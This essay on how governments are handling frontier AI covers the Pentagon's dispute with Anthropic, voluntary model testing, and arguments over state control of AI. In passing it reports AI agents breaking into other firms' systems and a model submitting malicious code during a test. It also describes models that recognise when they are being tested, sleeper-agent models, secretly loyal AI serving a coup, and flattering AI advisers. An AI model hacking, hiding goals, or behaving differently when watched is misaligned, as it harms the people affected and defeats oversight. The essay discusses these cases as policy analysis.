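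The Pentagon had a serious argument. An army that builds its operations around software needs to know that the supplier will not disable part of it during a war. Democracies also normally leave such decisions to elected leaders, not companies. But a customer with this worry can buy from someone else. The government went further by declaring Anthropic a security risk, which put pressure on other companies to drop it. Agencies had traditionally used this power against hostile or compromised suppliers, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

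Courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down one in August as unlawful retaliation. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery, but the majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

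Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to it, because it has overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

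Independent courts, which Weingast saw as a way to make a strong state's promises credible, have given Anthropic some protection. The California court temporarily blocked one designation within weeks and struck it down in August, but the other still keeps the company from selling to the Pentagon. Few smaller firms could afford such a long legal fight. Because a judge has found that the government retaliated against Anthropic once, outsiders have reason to wonder whether security was the only motive for the June order. A government that wants people to trust its emergency decisions should avoid using security powers in contract disputes.

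### Voluntary review

Executive Order 14409 of June 2 was the administration's attempt at a regular procedure. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that Trump had invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation. The draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some in industry wanted 14 days. The signed version gave officials 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

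Under the order, agencies write a secret test of how well a model can hack. Models that score above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks for early access to them, which companies may refuse. The framework for these reviews was ready by its August 1 deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Federal agencies had missed many other AI deadlines since 2019.

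The White House then kept the framework confidential. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that outsiders could not tell what standards the government applied, and that companies did not have to disclose whether they had taken part. Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and found the process productive.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But the government could publish the rules of the process without the test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for choosing the trusted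 partners who get a model first, so officials could give this valuable privilege to friends. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, which take no money from AI developers, check the NSA's work.

### Break-ins and a "morally binding" pact

During the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to several companies broke into other firms' computers. A government caused a similar incident in July, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access on and safeguards off, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted. In October it published an investigation of the test, disclosing more than most agencies do about their accidents.

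Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the American testing framework arrived weeks after the break-ins. It was not really a response to them, since Trump had ordered it in June. The main American response came on September 29, when he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

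1. It will monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor will check it too.
4. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord at length. The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it. The same day, he ordered the government to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

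The accord is better than a statement of principles because it lists specific duties, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. Lawmakers might also use its text in a future law. But it sets no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risk.

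By then the government had recalled a model over a flaw that had caused no known harm, but had responded to actual break-ins with a promise. One argument for leniency is that companies had disclosed some of the incidents themselves and might hide later ones if they expected punishment. California's law addresses this problem by requiring large developers to report critical incidents, so disclosure no longer depends on goodwill. The federal government could require the same without penalizing companies for the accidents they report.

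### Declarations in November

International agreement has become harder since Bletchley. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

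Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley declaration, including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, but it committed them to little beyond further discussion. The Paris Call is somewhat more substantive, but far fewer governments have joined it. Sharing warnings could be useful even in a small group, because a flaw that one company finds may well exist in its competitors' models. However, the call cannot restrain a race between the United States and China while both stay out.

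Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. That deadline is ambitious. Governments have spent more than a year on one annex to the Pandemic Agreement without finishing it, even though they began after a recent pandemic had killed millions of people.

### Early, late, too much or too little

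Governments did best when they created institutions before they needed them. Britain set up its testing institute in 2023, and the EU wrote duties for general-purpose models into law while those models were still fairly weak. Both can now examine systems that officials barely foresaw at the time. Biden's order came equally early, but because it was an executive order, a later president could revoke it.

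The United States was late in preparing for models that can hack. Anthropic showed what Mythos could do in April, but Trump did not order a testing process until June, after weeks of argument within the administration. Agencies had 60 days to work, so even if he had signed in late May as planned, they would not have been ready when Jassy called on June 11. They would have been ready if the 60 days had begun in early April. The administration deserves credit for responding to new evidence and admitting, despite its commitment to light regulation, that some models needed checking. But it had not planned for the possibility that waiting would turn out to be wrong.

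The federal government went too far against one company in March and June, and has required too little of the others. No federal law requires an American developer to show the government a dangerous model, test it or delay its release. Amodei and others have proposed such a law. Until Congress passes one, officials who learn of a danger can only ask for voluntary cooperation or use a power that lawmakers designed for something else.

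The new testing process also covers only hacking. Officials wrote it after a scare about hacking, and its focus is narrow in the same way as that of Britain's pandemic plans, which concentrated on influenza. The order's definition of a covered model does not mention the ability to help design a biological virus or to evade the developer's control. The September accord mentions biological and chemical threats but leaves companies to look for them.

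## Projections of how advanced AI will change the state

The governments that let pandemic plans lapse and invaded Iraq relied on human officials to read reports, give advice and carry out orders. Future governments may use AI for much of this work. Researchers have projected that this change could leave the state behind the companies it is supposed to oversee, make it too strong for its citizens to control, or make it wiser.

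### A government that falls behind

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, warns that the US government is adopting AI too slowly to handle the dangers AI will create. At the time, private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were especially far behind.

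Most of the causes predate AI. Agencies struggle to hire technical staff, are slow to buy software, and keep much of their data in incompatible systems or still on paper. Officials who try a new tool take a risk and get little reward if it saves money.

Even a constant delay could become more serious as AI improves. Suppose the best tools double in ability every year and the government is always two years behind. If the best tools score 4 on some scale today, the government's tools score 1. In two years the scores would be 16 and 4, so the gap would grow from 3 to 12.

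Vaintrob fears that regulators who cannot follow what companies' AI systems are doing may not notice when a company breaks a rule, and may come to depend on the same companies for tools and advice. Vaintrob also fears that a crisis will push agencies that put off using AI to install it in a hurry, with little testing and few people who understand it.

Newer figures show a smaller gap in employees' use of AI. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43 percent of American public employees told the polling company Gallup in late 2025 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41 percent of private employees. Private employees were more likely to use it several times a week (25 percent compared with 21 percent) and to say their organization had a clear AI strategy (53 percent compared with 37 percent). The comparison somewhat favors the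 government, because more of its employees do office work, where AI is most useful.

Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up 69 percent in a year, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Nearly 60 percent of the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development were still at the pilot stage or earlier. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks.

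These figures weaken Vaintrob's claim that officials are slow to use AI, but they do less to ease the worry about oversight. Drafting letters with a chatbot does not make an official better able to judge whether a frontier model is safe. Such judgments require specialists, and Brookings counted only 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, may have made adoption harder despite its promise to modernize the government.

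Vaintrob recommends higher pay for technical staff, faster purchasing and better data systems, starting with the agencies that matter most for AI security. Safeguards should be few and simple enough that agencies will keep them in an emergency. In case the government remains slow to adopt AI, outside experts could form teams ready to join it at short notice, and independent auditors or foreign institutes could prepare to take over some of the government's oversight.

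### Two ways out of the corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could make the state either too weak or too strong relative to society. They apply Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor, in which state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

One projection is a weak state, or "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Companies, criminals and ordinary people might get powerful AI before officials do. They could then hide money in arrangements too complicated for investigators to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also overwhelm the government agencies meant to monitor them.

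AI could make the state too strong, a "despotic Leviathan". Police now overlook most minor offenses because watching everyone would cost too much. If AI could monitor every camera continuously, a government could punish every offense. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections, as human drivers often do. A government that held people to the same standard would be oppressive even without passing new laws, and it could choose to enforce that standard only against its critics.

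The same AI tool can make a government fairer or more oppressive. The US tax service audits many low-paid workers who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its crude software to check. Better AI could also check the complicated returns of the rich, but a president could use it to search for errors in the returns of political opponents.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that the most important danger inside government may be centralization. When thousands of officials decide cases, many people influence how the state treats its citizens. If one AI system decides them all, whoever sets its goals has that influence alone. The researchers want people to keep meaningful oversight of such systems, but nobody can measure how much new power a state could gain before its citizens lost control of it.

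### Orders that nobody can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to seize power, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. One version would go like this:

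1. The government adopts AI for ordinary reasons. Robots spare soldiers' lives, a rival is building them too, and AI officials are faster and cheaper than human ones.
2. Someone has to decide what these systems will do if the leader's orders conflict with the law. The leader presses for obedience, or officials leave the question unsettled because they are in a hurry.
3. The leader gives an illegal order, such as to arrest members of the legislature. Human officers might have refused, and human officials might have stalled or warned the press. The AI systems obey.
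4. Citizens go on strike, and the government replaces them with AI as well.
5. The leader no longer needs even the people who supported the coup, and can replace them too.

Identical AI systems would also remove the protection that comes from needing many people to carry out an order. If an illegal order requires 20 officers who each have a 90 percent chance of obeying, and they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 12 percent of the time. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of all 20 obeying would be close to 90 percent. Real officers influence one another, and a coup may need only a few battalions, so the human check is weaker than this calculation suggests. But if developers could train a model to refuse illegal orders reliably, every copy would refuse, and an AI army might be safer than a human one.

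It could be very hard to check whether an AI model would refuse to help someone seize power. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to them. Those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including some that the military uses. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI might also seize power by using it to design new weapons or hack into the military's robots.

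It is well established that rulers depend on their followers, but the rest of the argument is conjecture. It depends on AI outperforming the best human experts at tasks such as military planning, and most routes also depend on armed forces or governments having handed over much of their work to AI. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that AI was far from having such abilities.

The early steps are easier to believe because a government can want obedient AI without planning a coup, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. A supplier that limits what its AI will do can act as a check on the government.

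Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Developers should train AI to follow the law, check it for hidden loyalties and give several independent groups access to their best models. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but leaders who never see a clear opportunity to seize power may never try. Those who would lose most from a coup also have a reason to agree on safeguards before anyone knows who could carry one out.

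### AI forecasters catch up with people

The hope that AI will make governments wiser rests on firmer evidence, because researchers can score forecasts. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

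The cup's entrants may not be the world's best forecasters. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. The table gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

| Period | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
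| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so an agency that wanted good AI forecasts would have to know which systems to trust.

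The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) also supports the finding that AI has roughly caught up. It compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records, but the institute had last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate. Some ForecastBench questions also come with a prediction market's current price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, an agency could have done about as well by copying the market price.

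The clearest advantage of AI forecasting is that it is cheap and fast. A forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. Officials could ask about hundreds of possibilities that no human team would have time to study.

The forecasts that matter most to a government may be harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse at conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else does. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Serious cyberattacks might be more likely in years when a government restricts an AI model, but only because it restricts models that are dangerous. To learn whether the restriction helped, an official would need a forecast of its effect, and researchers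 are only beginning to test whether AI can provide one.

The contests also cover months rather than years, and AI forecasters have a poor record on questions about AI. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. That summer, the best human and AI forecasters had given only a 5 percent chance of this happening by the end of the year.

### Whether leaders would listen

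Many warnings that governments ignored, such as the findings of Exercise Cygnus and Brooksley Born's questions about derivatives, were good enough to act on. A more accurate forecast would not have changed officials' priorities or won over Born's more powerful opponents.

Governments have already failed to act promptly on some correct warnings from AI. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested a system for detecting fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the system had flagged did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the flags.

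AI could still make advice easier to use. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that leaders can seldom decide what to do from a probability alone. They also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances, and they could question an AI system about this for as long as they liked. If governments published the forecasts, legislators and journalists could also ask why a minister had ignored a system with a good record.

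An AI adviser might also tell leaders what they want to hear, because developers often train models on people's approval. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this to an episode in ancient China in which the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and then punished the officials who said it was a deer. An agreeable AI would also reinforce the credulity that Friedman found in officials.

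Niu also warns that a ruler who approves polished AI drafts without checking the evidence behind them loses much of the power that comes with the title. In data from 2016 to 2024, countries with more capable and more digitized governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Those governments may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have been better at keeping them out of the public record.

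### Early signs

No historical case can test these projections directly, because no past government could replace its army with software or ask a machine for thousands of forecasts. The adoption figures describe today's office tools, and the contests use questions that other people chose. Applying either to a world with AGI requires guessing how fast AI will improve and how leaders will use it.

| Projection | Signs in favor | Signs against |
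|---|---|---|
| The state falls behind | Regulators rely on companies to explain their own models | Government testers regularly find flaws that developers missed |
| The state grows too strong | Leaders demand military or police AI that puts their orders above the law | Outsiders can confirm that the systems refuse illegal orders |
| The state gets wiser | Agencies score AI forecasts and change plans because of them | Leaders try one AI system after another until they get the answer they want |

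### Wiser and more dangerous

A government could become wiser and too powerful at the same time, because good advice helps leaders achieve bad aims as well as good ones. Forethought notes that a head of state could use AI's strategic advice to get loyal systems into the military and to judge which of them would help in a coup. The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 misjudged their troops. With a good AI adviser, they might have known which units would refuse orders and found others, or waited until they no longer needed soldiers.

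One part of a government could also become too strong while the rest fell behind. If the armed forces and the president's office adopted AI quickly and the legislature and courts did not, the people responsible for stopping an abuse might not understand it in time. If legislators, judges and opposition parties had AI advice as good as the president's, they could recognize a plan to seize power while people could still refuse to carry it out.

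## Whether relying on governments lowers or raises the risk

AI could make a state better at protecting its citizens or at oppressing them, so people who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about how much to involve governments. An online argument from April 2024 contains some of the clearest statements of each side. The participants offered little data, but later events make it possible to check some of their claims.

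### The case against government control

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) accepts that private companies have poor incentives and may develop AI too fast, but he denies that this is enough reason to give governments more control, because their incentives may be worse. Politicians answer to one country's voters at the next election, while most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on other countries and later generations. Tabarrok expects politicians to neglect that harm, as he thinks they have neglected public debt and climate change.

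He also expects governments to keep racing to use AI in their armed forces, whatever rules they set for companies. His precedent is nuclear technology, which governments strictly controlled while they built huge arsenals and let the civilian power industry stagnate. Rules on AI could likewise hold back useful products and leave the most dangerous uses unrestricted.

Armed forces have indeed largely escaped AI rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. When the Pentagon insisted that AI companies allow "all lawful use" of their products, Platformer pointed out that essentially no federal law governs military AI, so the word "lawful" ruled out very little. But David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this is no reason to leave companies unregulated, because a government can militarize AI whether or not it regulates them. Companies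 also do much of the basic research, so rules that slow them would slow military AI too, at least while armed forces depend on commercial models.

Tabarrok warns that even a successful campaign can backfire. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act in 1970, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they build or approve. He says the law now obstructs clean energy because oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. Fear of AI can also be diverted to a different problem. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind.

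One bad law is weak evidence of how new laws usually turn out. A forum member called tlevin replied that Tabarrok would have to show that such failures are more common, or more relevant to AI, than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded gasoline and CFCs. Another member, Mjreard, added that the alternative to a good proposal is seldom no regulation at all. People who persuaded Germany to fund solar research in the early 2000s did a lot of good without having to support the country's restrictions on nuclear power.

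### The retiring farmer

On LessWrong, where people also debated the essay, a commenter asked why anyone would trust companies instead, since they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners often look further ahead than officials do. An owner can sell the asset, while a politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell. A farmer about to retire, for example, has a reason not to exhaust the soil in the last season, because that would lower the price of the farm. If the damage would cost later owners $5,000 a year, a well-informed buyer would pay $100,000 less at an interest rate of 5 percent.

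The argument works for soil because a buyer can test the soil and the damage stays on the farm. Investors cannot easily tell how safe an unreleased AI model is, and most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Shareholders in a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than $1 trillion, however many people its model kills. The company also gains little by holding back if its rivals would run the same risk anyway. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways" and asks whether anyone can rely on governments to improve them.

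The commenter objected to Tabarrok's view of politicians, replying that if they followed only their own interests, they would obey the highest bidder once elected and democracy would be pointless. That is a fair objection to the extreme version of his view, but even politicians who care about the future get little reward for acting on it. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that spending on disaster preparedness won votes.

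### Rules that are hard to capture

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently left OpenAI, replied to Tabarrok. He agreed that regulation often goes wrong but said governments had to try anyway, because worlds that leave AGI unregulated are "even more doomed". He compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but can still be the right choice for a patient who will probably die without it.

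Kokotajlo worried most about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. He had once called this the most likely outcome. In particular, he feared a pause that would exempt the large companies that most needed to stop. He therefore preferred rules that companies would find hard to bend, such as a duty to tell the public what their internal systems can do. He also thought a simple pause would be harder to corrupt than a more complicated policy.

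In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) called on the government to slow the race to automate AI research and proposed a test of whether a slowdown is genuine. If it is, progress toward automation at OpenAI and Anthropic will fall below its current trend. This is a good test, but the companies hold most of the data, so it would depend on strict reporting rules.

Some advocates of preparation share part of Tabarrok's concern. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might do it badly. They recommend preparing for a slowdown, but only through steps that would have little downside or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves small. They also want to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

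### When the state causes the catastrophe

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought that rules strict enough to satisfy someone who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 80 percent might themselves cause a catastrophe. They could lead to totalitarian rule, or give control to officials who were worse than companies at alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Ngo was not sure how likely this was, but he thought it might be likely enough that people who put the risk at 10 percent were no longer natural allies of those who put it above 80.

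He also rejected the idea that a desperate situation justifies desperate measures. Quoting the researcher Scott Garrabrant, he argued that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do. Their best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case a drastic measure could ruin a situation that was going well.

The evidence on whether officials would be worse at alignment is mixed. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, told Tabarrok that many smart colleagues there took misalignment seriously, though he called this "contingent and precious". The institute has since found flaws in leading models, while the White House removed the director of its American counterpart after four days. Testing a company's model is much easier than building a safe one, so neither body's record shows how a state-run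 AI project would perform.

Kokotajlo and another participant, Wei Dai, thought AGI could bring about totalitarian rule even if regulators played no part. Dai's parents had lived under a totalitarian government, and he supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent another such government. Forethought's coup scenarios, in which the head of a company could use secretly loyal AI to seize power, support their concern.

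Governments may also take control of AI whether or not safety advocates ask them to. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that nation states have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, and that frontier AI now challenges that monopoly. If states respond as they have before, opposing safety rules will not stop them from taking control. People who fear state power might do better to argue about the form that control takes. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) is most wary of measures that reduce competition among AI developers, restrict advanced AI to a few people or hand more control to a supposedly good AI.

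### The sleepwalking argument

Some optimists think governments will respond to the danger without much prompting. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argued that forecasters too often assume people will sleepwalk into a disaster. Marx, for example, did not expect the ruling classes to try to avert a revolution. Before 2000, some people predicted widespread computer failures without allowing for the work that would prevent them.

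Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. A frightening prediction may prompt people to act and so prevent the disaster it describes.

As counterexamples, commenters pointed out that diplomats had about a month to prevent the First World War and failed, and that banks took reckless risks before the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert had claimed only that people expect sleepwalking too often, not that it never happens. Testing that claim would require a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to collect.

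In response he listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
2. People cannot clearly see whether it is coming.
3. Voters care more about other things.
4. Rivals are in conflict, or each hopes that others will bear the cost.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

The third condition has weakened in the United States. In one exit poll from November 2026, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of them were probably thinking of electricity bills, but Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want safety rules even if the rules slow development.

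The other conditions still apply to some degree. AI is advancing quickly, the United States and China are rivals, and alignment remains unsolved. Recent break-ins by AI agents made some of the danger visible, but Kokotajlo warned that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so their good behavior in tests will soon reveal little. A worried public could therefore still fail to prevent a disaster.

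### What became of Barnett's prediction

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, made a similar argument about AI. He predicted that society would adopt broad safety rules by default and tighten them as AI became more powerful. He therefore urged people worried about AI to spend less effort on demanding regulation and more on making sure the rules were good. Technology laws can go wrong, as in 1998, when the US Congress banned people from bypassing copy protection even if the copying itself was legal.

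One of Barnett's main pieces of evidence was President Biden's executive order on AI, then two days old. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. Tech Policy Press noted that Congress passed almost nothing on AI in 2025 apart from a law on nonconsensual intimate images, though the states were more active. That August, forecasters on Metaculus (2025) gave only about a 35 percent chance that the federal government would require safety checks on AI models before January 2029.

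The prediction now looks more plausible. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a new frontier model made officials reconsider safety concerns they had almost sneered at a year earlier. They began to intervene in model releases without a law authorizing them to do so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Yet the official reviews of new models remained voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law and Trump could veto any that passed.

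Barnett was right that governments would pay attention as AI became more capable, but he gave too much weight to an order that the next president could cancel. His concern about the quality of government measures has held up well, since the June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline was the kind of hasty measure he feared. His most specific forecast, a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules before 2035 for uncovering deception by the most powerful models, is still open.

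Safety advocates lobbied for many of the measures, so it is hard to say how much of this happened by default. China regulated chatbots in 2023 even though fears of an AI catastrophe had less influence there, so governments will probably adopt some rules without such lobbying. But China's rules dealt mainly with content, and Barnett's critics doubted that rules adopted by default would address the hardest dangers.

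### How the starting risk changes the answer

People who trust governments equally can still disagree about a measure because they start from different estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a measure halves that risk but adds 5 percentage points of risk that the state itself causes a catastrophe. For someone whose initial estimate is 80 percent, the total falls to 40 + 5 = 45 percent. For someone who starts at 10 percent, it stays at 10, and for someone who starts at 4 percent, it rises to 7.

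A measure that removes a fraction r of the AI risk and adds s percentage points of state-caused risk lowers the total only when the starting AI risk is above s/r. Here that threshold is 5/0.5, or 10 percent. The table shows the total risk after the measure for different estimates of the state-caused risk.

| Starting risk | State adds 1 point | State adds 5 points | State adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
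| 80% | 41% | 45% | 60% |
| 50% | 26% | 30% | 45% |
| 25% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| 10% | 6% | 10% | 25% |
| 4% | 3% | 7% | 22% |
| Break-even starting risk | 2% | 10% | 40% |

Whether someone should support the measure depends on their trust in the state as well as their starting estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and trusts the state should support it, while someone who puts the risk at 25 percent but deeply distrusts the state should oppose it.

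Well-informed people's starting estimates span much of this range. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, likens the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and easily as they can. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Barnett's 2024 estimate was not much above 10 percent. Christiano stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

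A stricter measure shows why Ngo thought the two groups might stop being allies. Suppose it removes 90 percent of the AI risk but adds 20 percentage points of state-caused risk. Someone who puts the AI risk at 80 percent would expect a total risk of 28 percent and prefer this measure to the milder one. Someone who puts the AI risk at 10 percent would expect a total of 21 percent, about twice the risk of doing nothing.

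These calculations assume that a measure removes the same share of the risk whatever the starting point, which may be false. If "80 percent" means an 80 percent chance that catastrophe is unavoidable, no measure can help in those cases. In the remaining 20 percent, a 5 percent chance of a state-caused catastrophe adds 1 percentage point, raising the total to 81 percent. Garrabrant's advice fits this situation best.

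The calculation also has to start from an estimate of the risk without the measure, which in Schubert's terms is a warning rather than a prediction. Amodei's and Barnett's figures are overall forecasts that may already allow for some government action, so they could understate this risk. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is closer to what is required, because it describes what would happen if developers took the fastest path.

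Adding the two risks together assumes that the two catastrophes cannot both happen, but this matters little. If they were independent, the 45 percent in the first example would be 43 percent. The assumption that they are equally bad matters more. One participant in the 2024 debate considered extinction preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. The break-even point in the first example doubles to 20 percent for someone who thinks the state-caused catastrophe would be twice as bad as the other. It drops to 5 percent for someone who considers it half as bad because they expect a dictatorship to fall eventually.

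The example leaves out the benefits that a measure might delay. Barnett noted that about 0.7 percent of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent nearly all those deaths, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to save more people now alive than would die because of the delay. Kokotajlo accepted that threshold for people who care mainly about the present generation, and thought a pause close to the arrival of AGI would cut the risk by 10 percentage points or more. Barnett doubted that the proposed ways of using a pause would reduce the risk that much. People who give more weight to future generations would accept a smaller reduction.

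Finally, Kokotajlo thought some regulation would reduce the danger from the state, whereas in the example government involvement can only increase it. If companies had to disclose what their internal systems could do, both their executives and a president would find it harder to run a secret AGI project. A measure that lowered the risks from both companies and the state would be worth supporting whatever one's starting estimate of those risks, provided its drawbacks were not too great.

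## What each strategy asks of governments

Plans for transformative AI range from a duty to disclose what AI systems can do, which requires little of a government, to having the government build the technology itself, which requires much more. Six strategies cover most proposals, and each relies on officials to foresee some things, carry out others and resist particular temptations.

### A government-run project

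Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take over the development of superintelligence. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the plan as a ban on private work on transformative AI and a government project that would cost trillions of dollars and start in perhaps 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought that companies could not protect their models' weights from Chinese spies, and that no private executive should control something so powerful.

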